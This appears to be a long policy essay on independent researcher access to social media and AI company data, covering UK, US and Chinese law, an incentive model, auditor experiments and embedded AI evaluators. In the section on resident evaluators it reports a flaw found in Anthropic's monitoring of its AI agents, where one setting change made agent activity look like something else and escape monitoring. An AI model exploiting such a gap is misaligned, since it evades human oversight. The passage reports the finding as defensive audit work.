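The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets a minister require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. This power has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but companies don't have to share anything under it until the minister makes regulations.

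Those regulations could set up an application process and "researcher access notices" ordering companies to supply information. They could also require both sides to pay fees, allow inspections, and create fines or criminal offences for companies that refuse. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set, and the minister must consult companies, researchers and regulators beforehand.

Under the Act, research is independent if it is not done on behalf of a regulated service. That would include research by journalists and campaign groups, but also by a marketing firm, so the regulations would probably have to narrow the definition. The regulations could cover the results of A/B tests, since the Act refers to "information" without limiting it to datasets. But they cannot override data protection law or force companies to disclose privileged legal advice.

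In July 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out three options for the government in *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*.

| Option | What researchers could get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the existing rules on scraping and data donation | Public posts and users' own records | Researchers bear the cost, and most non-public data stay closed |
| Make companies vet researchers and supply data, with a regulator to enforce the duty | Standard types of data | Researchers have no say in which data they get, when or in what form |
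| Appoint an independent intermediary | Potentially private and sensitive data | It would be expensive and might require a new public body |

The intermediary could vet researchers and give them access to data that companies host, pass specific requests to companies, or run a repository itself. A team that wanted the results of A/B tests on diet videos would probably need an intermediary that passes on requests, which is the model closest to the EU's system for vetted researchers. A repository would help only if it already held those results. Ofcom concluded that no single model would meet every need and that the government could combine them.

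The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce is a group of experts set up by the publicly funded programme Smart Data Research UK. In June 2026 it complained in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) that ministers had still not published a plan in response to Ofcom. One of its examples was Born in Bradford, a long-running health study whose researchers ask children how much time they spend online but cannot see what platforms show them.

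The Taskforce's final report followed in September. It recommends working on three routes to data access at different speeds (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The first is scraping, on which regulators could soon publish clearer guidance and for which Parliament could later add a legal safe harbour. The second is data donation, which could develop from one-off export files into a continuous feed that users agree to share. The third is a statutory intermediary, which *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) calls the most significant proposal. It is also the slowest, because it first needs agreement on its funding, governance and technical design.

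In March 2026 the government was asked when regulations would appear and replied that it had not yet published a consultation on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). In *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, expected a consultation later in the year. It warned that "online safety matters" could be a very broad subject and called the EU's experience "fraught". The Act lets ministers limit the regulations to certain services, researchers or kinds of information.

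Foreign policy may also be slowing researcher access in the UK. When Ofcom's report came out, Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms face UK push for researcher data access*, suggested that ministers might hesitate to impose new duties on American companies. Meta, X and TikTok have fought even Ofcom's own demands for moderation data, calling them "extremely onerous" when they urged a London court to strike them down, Law360 reported.

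The House of Commons Education Committee wants the government to restrict infinite scrolling and algorithm-driven content for under-18s, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). If the government agrees, it will need to know whether the restrictions work, but so far only the platform companies have been able to run the large experiments needed to find out.

### The American bill

The main proposal in the US is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which a Democratic and a Republican senator reintroduced on 1 December 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

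Under the bill, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds science. If it approved a project, the platform would have to make the research possible under strict privacy protections. PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary of the bill, lists the main conditions:

- Researchers must work at an American university or non-profit organisation.
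- The project must be non-commercial and in the public interest.
- The data must be necessary and proportionate.
- Researchers cannot request private messages, biometric data or precise locations.

The first condition is narrower than the EU's, which lets researchers anywhere apply. A team at a Dutch university could study an American platform's effects on Europeans under the DSA, but would apparently need an American partner to use PATA.

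The bill would also make platforms publish some information without a request. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) lists real-time data on viral posts, moderation statistics, an archive of adverts and descriptions of ranking algorithms. The data on viral posts would partly replace CrowdTangle, whose founder supports the bill. The descriptions would be less useful if companies could leave out the algorithms' weights.

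PATA would also protect people from lawsuits for automatically collecting public information, provided they followed privacy rules. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers were presumably in Germany, but a similar American project could continue after a threatening letter without having to pay for a trial. This protection might help outsiders sooner than the rest of the bill, because they would not need to wait for NSF approval.

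### State laws and the First Amendment

Some US states have tried to make platforms publish information themselves. Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 July 2025, comes closest to what someone studying ranking would want. It requires platforms to explain how they assess content quality and use those assessments in ranking. They must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users and publish certain results, such as how a change affected users' exposure to content they considered low quality.

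That could give the public the kind of evidence that vetted researchers in Europe are still waiting for. But the law doesn't require platforms to test how a change affects sleep or depression, and a company might describe an experiment too vaguely for outsiders to interpret it.

A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to disclose, among other things, how they use ranking algorithms. A federal appeals court sided with Texas in 2022. The Supreme Court sent the wider case back to lower courts in 2024 without reviewing the general disclosure rules, so it has not settled whether they are constitutional.

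The constitutional problem is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak, as well as to silence them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it curates a feed according to its own standards. It left open whether that applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. This matters because much of a modern feed is selected by predicting what people will click on.

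Even if ranking is protected speech, some disclosure rules may survive. Courts have traditionally been much more tolerant of laws that make a business give customers factual, uncontroversial information about its product than of laws that make it express a view. The burden of disclosure must still be reasonable.

A 2022 California law required social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and dealt with subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

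A rule that made platforms disclose how often users saw a post would be easier to defend, because a view count is a fact. The result of an A/B test on "extreme diet videos" depends on someone's judgment of which videos are extreme. Minnesota's law reduces this problem by relying partly on what users call low quality, but companies could still argue that the state has no right to make them publish internal tests.

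PATA would require companies to supply data to approved researchers, who would then publish their own conclusions. A judge might see this as closer to a regulator inspecting business records than to California forcing X to explain how it defines hate speech. Companies would probably reply that the records reveal their editorial choices.

### Could access rules lead to government pressure on speech?

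Critics of transparency laws also worry about what officials would do with the information. Eric Goldman, an American law professor, argued in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that companies forced to explain their editorial decisions may change those decisions to please whoever is checking them. An official could get a platform to remove a certain kind of post without ordering it to, just by asking repeatedly why such posts were still in people's feeds.

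In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, the attorney general of Texas demanded the company's internal documents on content moderation. A company facing such a demand has a reason to keep the attorney general happy, even if it has done nothing illegal.

Researchers could become part of the pressure, particularly if the government chooses or pays them. Under PATA, a federal agency would decide which projects went ahead. In April 2025, the NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation that could be used to infringe free speech. Another administration might favour misinformation research and reject studies of whether platforms suppress conservatives. Either way, the government would influence what outsiders could find out about political speech.

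Supporters reply that letting researchers see what a platform shows people is very different from telling the platform what to show. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports PATA and notes that researchers and journalists currently risk being sued for studying platforms. In its view, this lack of legal protection also restricts speech.

Secrecy also doesn't stop governments from pressuring companies. If an official privately persuaded a platform to demote posts about a protest, users might notice the posts getting fewer views but have no way to find out why. Exposure data and records of ranking changes could help a researcher establish what happened. Americans who distrust both the government and the platforms therefore have some reason to want outside access.

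How much political pressure a law creates depends largely on its details. Reports to an attorney general about "disinformation" give a politician ample material for applying that pressure. The risk is smaller if an independent body approves projects without regard to politics, officials never see the underlying data and researchers publish whatever they find. Ofcom argues in its report that researchers should be independent of governments as well as companies. That would be hard to guarantee under PATA while the NSF answers to the president.

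### The review of TikTok's code

The US has arranged inside access to one recommender system, though for national security reasons. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. Legislators feared the Chinese government could use the feed to influence TikTok's 170 million American users.

In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American operations to a joint venture owned mainly by other investors. ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. President Trump accepted the deal as a sale that satisfied the law. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement to a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

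According to terms published by Silver Lake, one of the investors, the venture will keep the recommender in Oracle's cloud and retrain it on American users' data. It will also review the source code continuously with help from Oracle, its "Trusted Security Partner". Oracle is also an investor, so most researchers would not call it an independent auditor.

Senator Edward Markey questioned both safeguards in a letter to the venture (Markey, 2026). TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, more than 3,000 times as many as X's 2025 release. A Justice Department official said Oracle had once estimated that a review would take three years, and doubted that a review could rule out malicious use of the platform's features. A small change that favours certain political videos may look much like an ordinary commercial adjustment. Markey added that reviewers might have to rush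 if ByteDance sent an urgent security update.

He also asked what the venture meant by "retraining", including whether it would retrain the whole recommender and which data it would use. He complained that the venture had disclosed little about either safeguard after four months, and asked for answers by 18 June.

The review would reveal even less about harm to users, because harm and foreign manipulation look different in the code. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl lingers over sad videos and the recommender shows her more of them. An engineer looking for Chinese interference could read all the relevant code and correctly conclude that the system was working as intended. Retraining the model on American data wouldn't necessarily help either, because if the venture kept the same ranking objective, the model could still learn that sad videos keep her watching.

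The people inside the arrangement could still learn a lot, because they have the code and the American data, and the venture controls the updates. The venture could run an A/B test of the retrained recommender against the old one to see which showed users more repetitive or distressing content, and survey users about how they felt. But the arrangement's stated purpose doesn't require such a test, and a security review is unlikely to include one.

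### China's algorithm registry

China regulates recommender systems more directly than the UK or the US. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, issued by the internet regulator and three other government bodies, took effect on 1 March 2022. They require companies to promote "mainstream" values, avoid algorithms that encourage addiction, and not show minors content that could harm them. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels used to target them.

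In China, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm within ten working days of launching the service. It must file the algorithm's type and area of use, an assessment of its risks and a description for the public. In a 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du found that the forms also required details of training data, including whether the company used personal or biometric information.

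The public sees much less than the regulator does. The regulator's first public list, released in August 2022, briefly described the functions of 30 algorithms from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The risk assessments and most of the technical information remained confidential.

Researchers can use the public entries to see which companies have registered algorithms and the stated purpose of each one. They could also run test accounts to see whether a feed matches its description. But the registry contains no exposure data or A/B test results, and the rules give researchers no right to request them. A team studying diet videos on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, could start with a registry entry but would need other sources to find out how many people were shown the videos.

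Chinese officials can get more access. Companies must cooperate with inspections and provide technical and data support, so the state could in principle examine the same records that European researchers are requesting. From November 2024 to February 2025, the internet regulator ran a campaign telling companies to deal with problems such as feeds that trap people in narrow interests. In 2025 Douyin published an explanation of its ranking, including a formula of the same basic kind as X's.

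Outsiders would still need the weights to use that formula. Without independent access, they also cannot tell whether the campaign made feeds healthier. The Chinese government can demand that evidence, but it also decides what platforms should promote, so it has reasons not to publish everything it finds.

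## Would outside access change what companies study?

Most of the access routes described so far give outsiders evidence that a company already has. If a platform has never tested how its feed affects teenagers' sleep, there are no results to request. Outside access would be much more useful if it also encouraged companies to run such tests, but it could just as easily discourage them.

### A model of the decision

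Suppose a video platform thinks there is a 50% chance that its feed harms some teenagers. A study to find out would cost $1 million. If the harm is real, fixing it would be worth $10 million to the company because fewer users would leave. But a written finding would have a 30% chance of leaking or coming out in court, which would add $50 million to the company's legal liability. All these numbers are invented.

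expected benefit = 0.5 × 10 = 5

expected cost = 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 8.5

The company doesn't run the study, even though a fix could be worth ten times what the study costs.

Now suppose outsiders have a 0.4 chance of finding the harm if the company leaves it unfixed, and that discovery would cost the company 40 in fines and lost advertising. By studying and fixing the harm, the company avoids a further expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8. The study's benefit rises to 13 while its cost stays at 8.5, so the study is now worthwhile.

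In general, the study pays if

p(B + qK − dL) > c

- p is the probability that the harm is real.
- B is what fixing it is worth to the company.
- q is the chance that outsiders find an unfixed harm, and K is what that costs the company.
- d is the chance that an internal finding becomes public, and L is the liability it adds.
- c is the cost of the study.

With these numbers, q has to exceed 0.175 before outsiders make any difference. Outsiders might pass that threshold for a feed full of angry political posts, but probably not for self-harm videos that reach one user in a hundred. Companies would then study the harms that outsiders can detect and keep neglecting the others.

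The company would still prefer to have no outsiders, because it could then do nothing and lose nothing. When outsiders have access, its best option is to run the study, at an expected net loss of 3.5. It would therefore pay up to 3.5 to keep them out, which may help explain why platforms put so much effort into blocking researchers.

Outside scrutiny can also discourage companies from doing their own research. If outsiders can read internal documents, or their work prompts lawsuits, a company's own findings become more likely to be made public, or more expensive when they are.

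| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the study pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside scrutiny | 5 | 8.5 | No |
| Outsiders have a 0.4 chance of finding an unfixed harm | 13 | 8.5 | Yes |
| They also raise the chance of disclosure from 0.3 to 0.6 | 13 | 16 | No |
| They leave that chance at 0.3 but raise the liability from 50 to 100 | 13 | 16 | No |

The result reverses once the chance of disclosure passes 0.48, or the liability passes 80.

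This part of the model has some support. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that courts can force auditors to hand over what they collect. In one case, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. They add that if inspections are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal risks that others avoid, which could discourage all companies from agreeing. Zuckerberg made a similar complaint when he compared Meta with Apple in his 2021 email.

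The model assumes that the study always gives the right answer, that the fix works before outsiders notice anything, and that the company won't fix a harm it hasn't studied. It also assumes that managers care only about money, although some of Meta's executives argued for research on other grounds. The most doubtful assumption is that a finding adds the same liability whether or not the company acts on it, since a jury would probably be more lenient with a company that fixed the problem quickly.

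### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The model depends on outsiders reporting what they find. The best experiment on how to get them to do this took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

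The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The other factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

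Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Under the DSA, platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in the control group did. The accounting firms therefore have a similar reason to avoid upsetting a client, though that doesn't mean they falsify their reports. The Commission or the national coordinators could assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all the platforms pay into. Few firms can do the work, though, so an assigned auditor might still hope to win other business from the same company.

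The larger difference is that the DSA sets no limit for feeds comparable to Gujarat's legal limit for particulates. In Gujarat, a second engineer could also check a reading at the same chimney. A randomly assigned auditor of a platform would have less reason to overlook a bad result, but might still have only the platform's own benchmark to check it against. The Gujarat experiment also changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked together, so copying only the random assignment might achieve less.

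The same four economists describe a related experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Gujarat's regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the regulator's staff were better at finding the worst polluters when they chose the factories themselves. For platforms, this suggests assigning the auditor at random but letting people who know the evidence decide what to examine.

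Neither experiment tested whether companies do more research. The factories already knew, or could easily have measured, what came out of their chimneys. But the first experiment suggests that companies reduce harm when they expect someone to measure it honestly.

### Naming companies in a public audit

Two audits of facial analysis software give more direct evidence of what companies do after outsiders find a fault. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ could identify people's gender from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, added two companies that the first audit had not named, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

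| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and improved a great deal. That must have taken some internal work, so the audit probably changed what they studied. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second test also reused the photographs from the first, so the companies could have tuned their software to them.

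Recommenders are harder to test from outside than image classifiers. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat a test of a classifier and count the wrong answers, but a feed differs for every user and has no correct order. When AlgorithmWatch reported that Instagram favoured pictures of people in swimwear, Facebook could dispute the method, and AlgorithmWatch lacked the data to settle the argument.

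Fixing facial analysis software also improves the product, while fixing a feed can reduce engagement. If the fix in the model costs the company 5 instead of earning it 10, the chance of outsiders finding the harm must exceed 0.55, instead of 0.175, for the study to be worthwhile for the company. Public audits are therefore likely to work best on faults that a company would want to fix anyway once it knew about them.

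### How much auditors need to see

Outsiders need the right kind of access to raise their chance of finding a harm. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to AI systems in general. The recommender examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example for a recommender |
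|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Feeds shown to test accounts |
| White-box | The system's full inner workings | The live ranking model, which the auditor could use to score any post |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built and used the system | Source code, logs of changes, A/B test results and internal studies |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find a failure but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. A company that knows the test can also correct the system's behaviour in the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault. They worry that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it gives people unwarranted confidence in the system.

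*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any useful audit. Such access shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than letting auditors inspect the model itself. The two papers don't really conflict, since neither treats black-box access as enough for every purpose. The Commission's finding that TikTok's main safeguard was ineffective shows how much tests of a feed's output can establish.

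White-box access would probably help less with a recommender than with a chatbot. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence for such access concerns finding hidden faults, such as inputs that make a language model ignore its safety training. An auditor with access to a platform's ranking model could work out why one post ranked above another, but still wouldn't know how the resulting feed affected users' sleep.

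Outside-the-box access matters more for finding out what a company has studied. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who know the results of internal evaluations can concentrate on what those evaluations missed. For example, an auditor might see that a platform had run 300 tests on teenagers and measured time spent in all of them without ever measuring sleep. In the model, though, this kind of access is also the most likely to make a company stop writing things down.

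Privacy and trade secrets need not prevent deep access. Auditors could develop their tests on mock data, then send the code to the company to run on the real system. That would suit research on viewing histories, because the auditors would never hold the records. Auditors could also work on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues still expect companies to limit access unless the law requires it, partly because a thorough audit could expose the companies to lawsuits.

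### A public register of experiments

Companies could also be required to list their experiments publicly. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, but registration probably made it harder for researchers to pick a flattering outcome after seeing the results.

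A register for platforms could list every A/B test above a certain size. Each entry would give the change tested, the number of users, the outcomes measured, the results and whether the company launched the change. The team studying diet videos would then know what to request. Minnesota's law already requires something like this. Delaying publication by a year or two would protect most trade secrets.

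Enforcement would matter. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that only 41% of trials had their results posted by the legal deadline.

A register could also discourage research into harm, because it makes disclosure almost certain. If d is 1 in the model, the study costs 26 and brings in 13, even with outsiders looking for the harm. A platform would still run A/B tests, since it needs them to improve the product, but it could avoid measuring anything embarrassing. To prevent this, a regulator could name a few outcomes that every large test must record, such as how much repetitive content minors saw.

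### Protection for internal research

Legal protection for a company's own research would make it less risky for the company to find a harm. American hospitals have similar protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can report medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and courts generally cannot make them hand over those reports. Patients can still use their ordinary medical records as evidence.

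Suppose a law reduced the added liability from 50 to 20 for a company that fixed the harm promptly. The study in the model would then cost 4 and bring in 5, so it would be worth doing even without outside scrutiny. If outsiders were looking for the harm, the study would be worth doing even if the company had to publish the finding, because it would cost 11 and bring in 13.

The protection has a serious drawback, because people who have already been hurt may need those documents to prove their case. New Mexico relied on Meta's internal research to show that the company had misled consumers. A company could also label ordinary business records as safety research to keep them out of court, much as Meta claimed legal privilege for its lawyers' messages to researchers.

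A narrower law could protect a study only if the company sends it to the regulator soon after finishing it and fixes the harm by a set date. Managers who read a study and did nothing would get no protection. The company would have less control over its findings than it has now, so the reduction in liability would have to be large enough to make up for that.

### Resident evaluators at AI companies

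Banking regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Two AI companies began trying a voluntary version in 2026. The trials are too new to show whether having outsiders on the premises changes what a company studies, but their terms show how much a company may agree to.

Charnock and colleagues describe a pilot that March, in which one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The employee tested the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like something else, so it was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. A platform's rules for demoting posts could easily have similar hidden faults.

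In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Platforms often give the same reasons for secrecy but don't offer outside evaluators this kind of access.

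*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data and privileged legal advice, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At a platform, the exception for legal advice would have the same drawback as the one in Meta's settlement.

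An earlier METR review shows why it helps to let outsiders read the private version of a document. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much lower factor.

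OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Its staff get six weeks, and OpenAI must approve each of them.
- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
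- OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- It can report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo Research has longer access, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can also publicly describe the limits on its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Researchers made the same complaint to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

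The right to describe refusals is valuable because it gives companies more to lose by refusing. Readers of the 2020 election studies learned what Meta had refused only because an official observer told them. Transluce can publish that kind of information itself. It also has to send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the managers it is assessing will see the findings that the public can't.

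Payment for outside assessments varies. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, as it announced in August. Few groups that study social media could do the same.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment in Gujarat supports that view. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

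A resident examiner at a platform could read proposals for ranking changes, ask engineers why they had dropped one, and notice that nobody had measured the effect on users' sleep. The auditor in Meta's settlement has some of these powers, but for a narrower purpose. Examiners who work alongside a platform's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. American banking law addresses part of this problem by making some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

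### Who controls the research

The designs differ in who controls each stage. For assigned auditors, registers and protected research, the table shows how a law could arrange them.

| Design | Who picks the question? | Who pays? | Who can order an experiment? | Who can block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current DSA audit | The law sets the duties, and the auditor chooses the tests | The platform | The auditor can test the algorithm | Nobody, but the platform can remove confidential information |
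| Regulator-assigned auditor | The regulator | All platforms, through a common fund | The regulator, if the law allows it | Nobody, apart from narrow redactions |
| Experiment register | The company, apart from any compulsory outcomes | The company | Only the company | Nobody |
| Protected internal research | The company | The company | Only the company | The company, though the regulator gets a copy |
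| METR at Anthropic | METR, within its risk assessments | METR's donors | METR, as far as its internal tools allow | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, within an agreed scope | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce, on the models OpenAI provides | OpenAI, for results on internal-only models |

Companies can influence which questions outsiders choose to study. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas it wants outsiders to examine. A company usually knows where its problems are, so its suggestions can save time. But it may also suggest areas where it expects to do well, as Wagner suspected when Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first.

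Blocking publication and delaying it have different effects. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay can protect users, particularly if a report would show criminals how to exploit a fault. In the model, the delay also gives the company a reason to act quickly. But Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before an assessor publishes anything. If companies used that right whenever the findings were bad, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

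The power to order an experiment matters more for recommenders than for most AI models. METR or Transluce can test a model by giving it tasks, without involving the public. A feed's effect on sleep or depression can only be measured in people, so a large test usually needs the platform's participation. An examiner who can read every document but cannot order a test may find that nobody knows the effect and be unable to measure it.

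That power would need limits. A regulator should not make a platform switch off a safeguard for a random group of teenagers to see whether they get worse, and the reported death of a boy in TikTok's control group shows how badly such a test can go. The regulator could instead order the platform to try a promising safeguard on half of the users who don't have it yet. An ethics board would approve the plan and stop the test early if one group was clearly doing worse.
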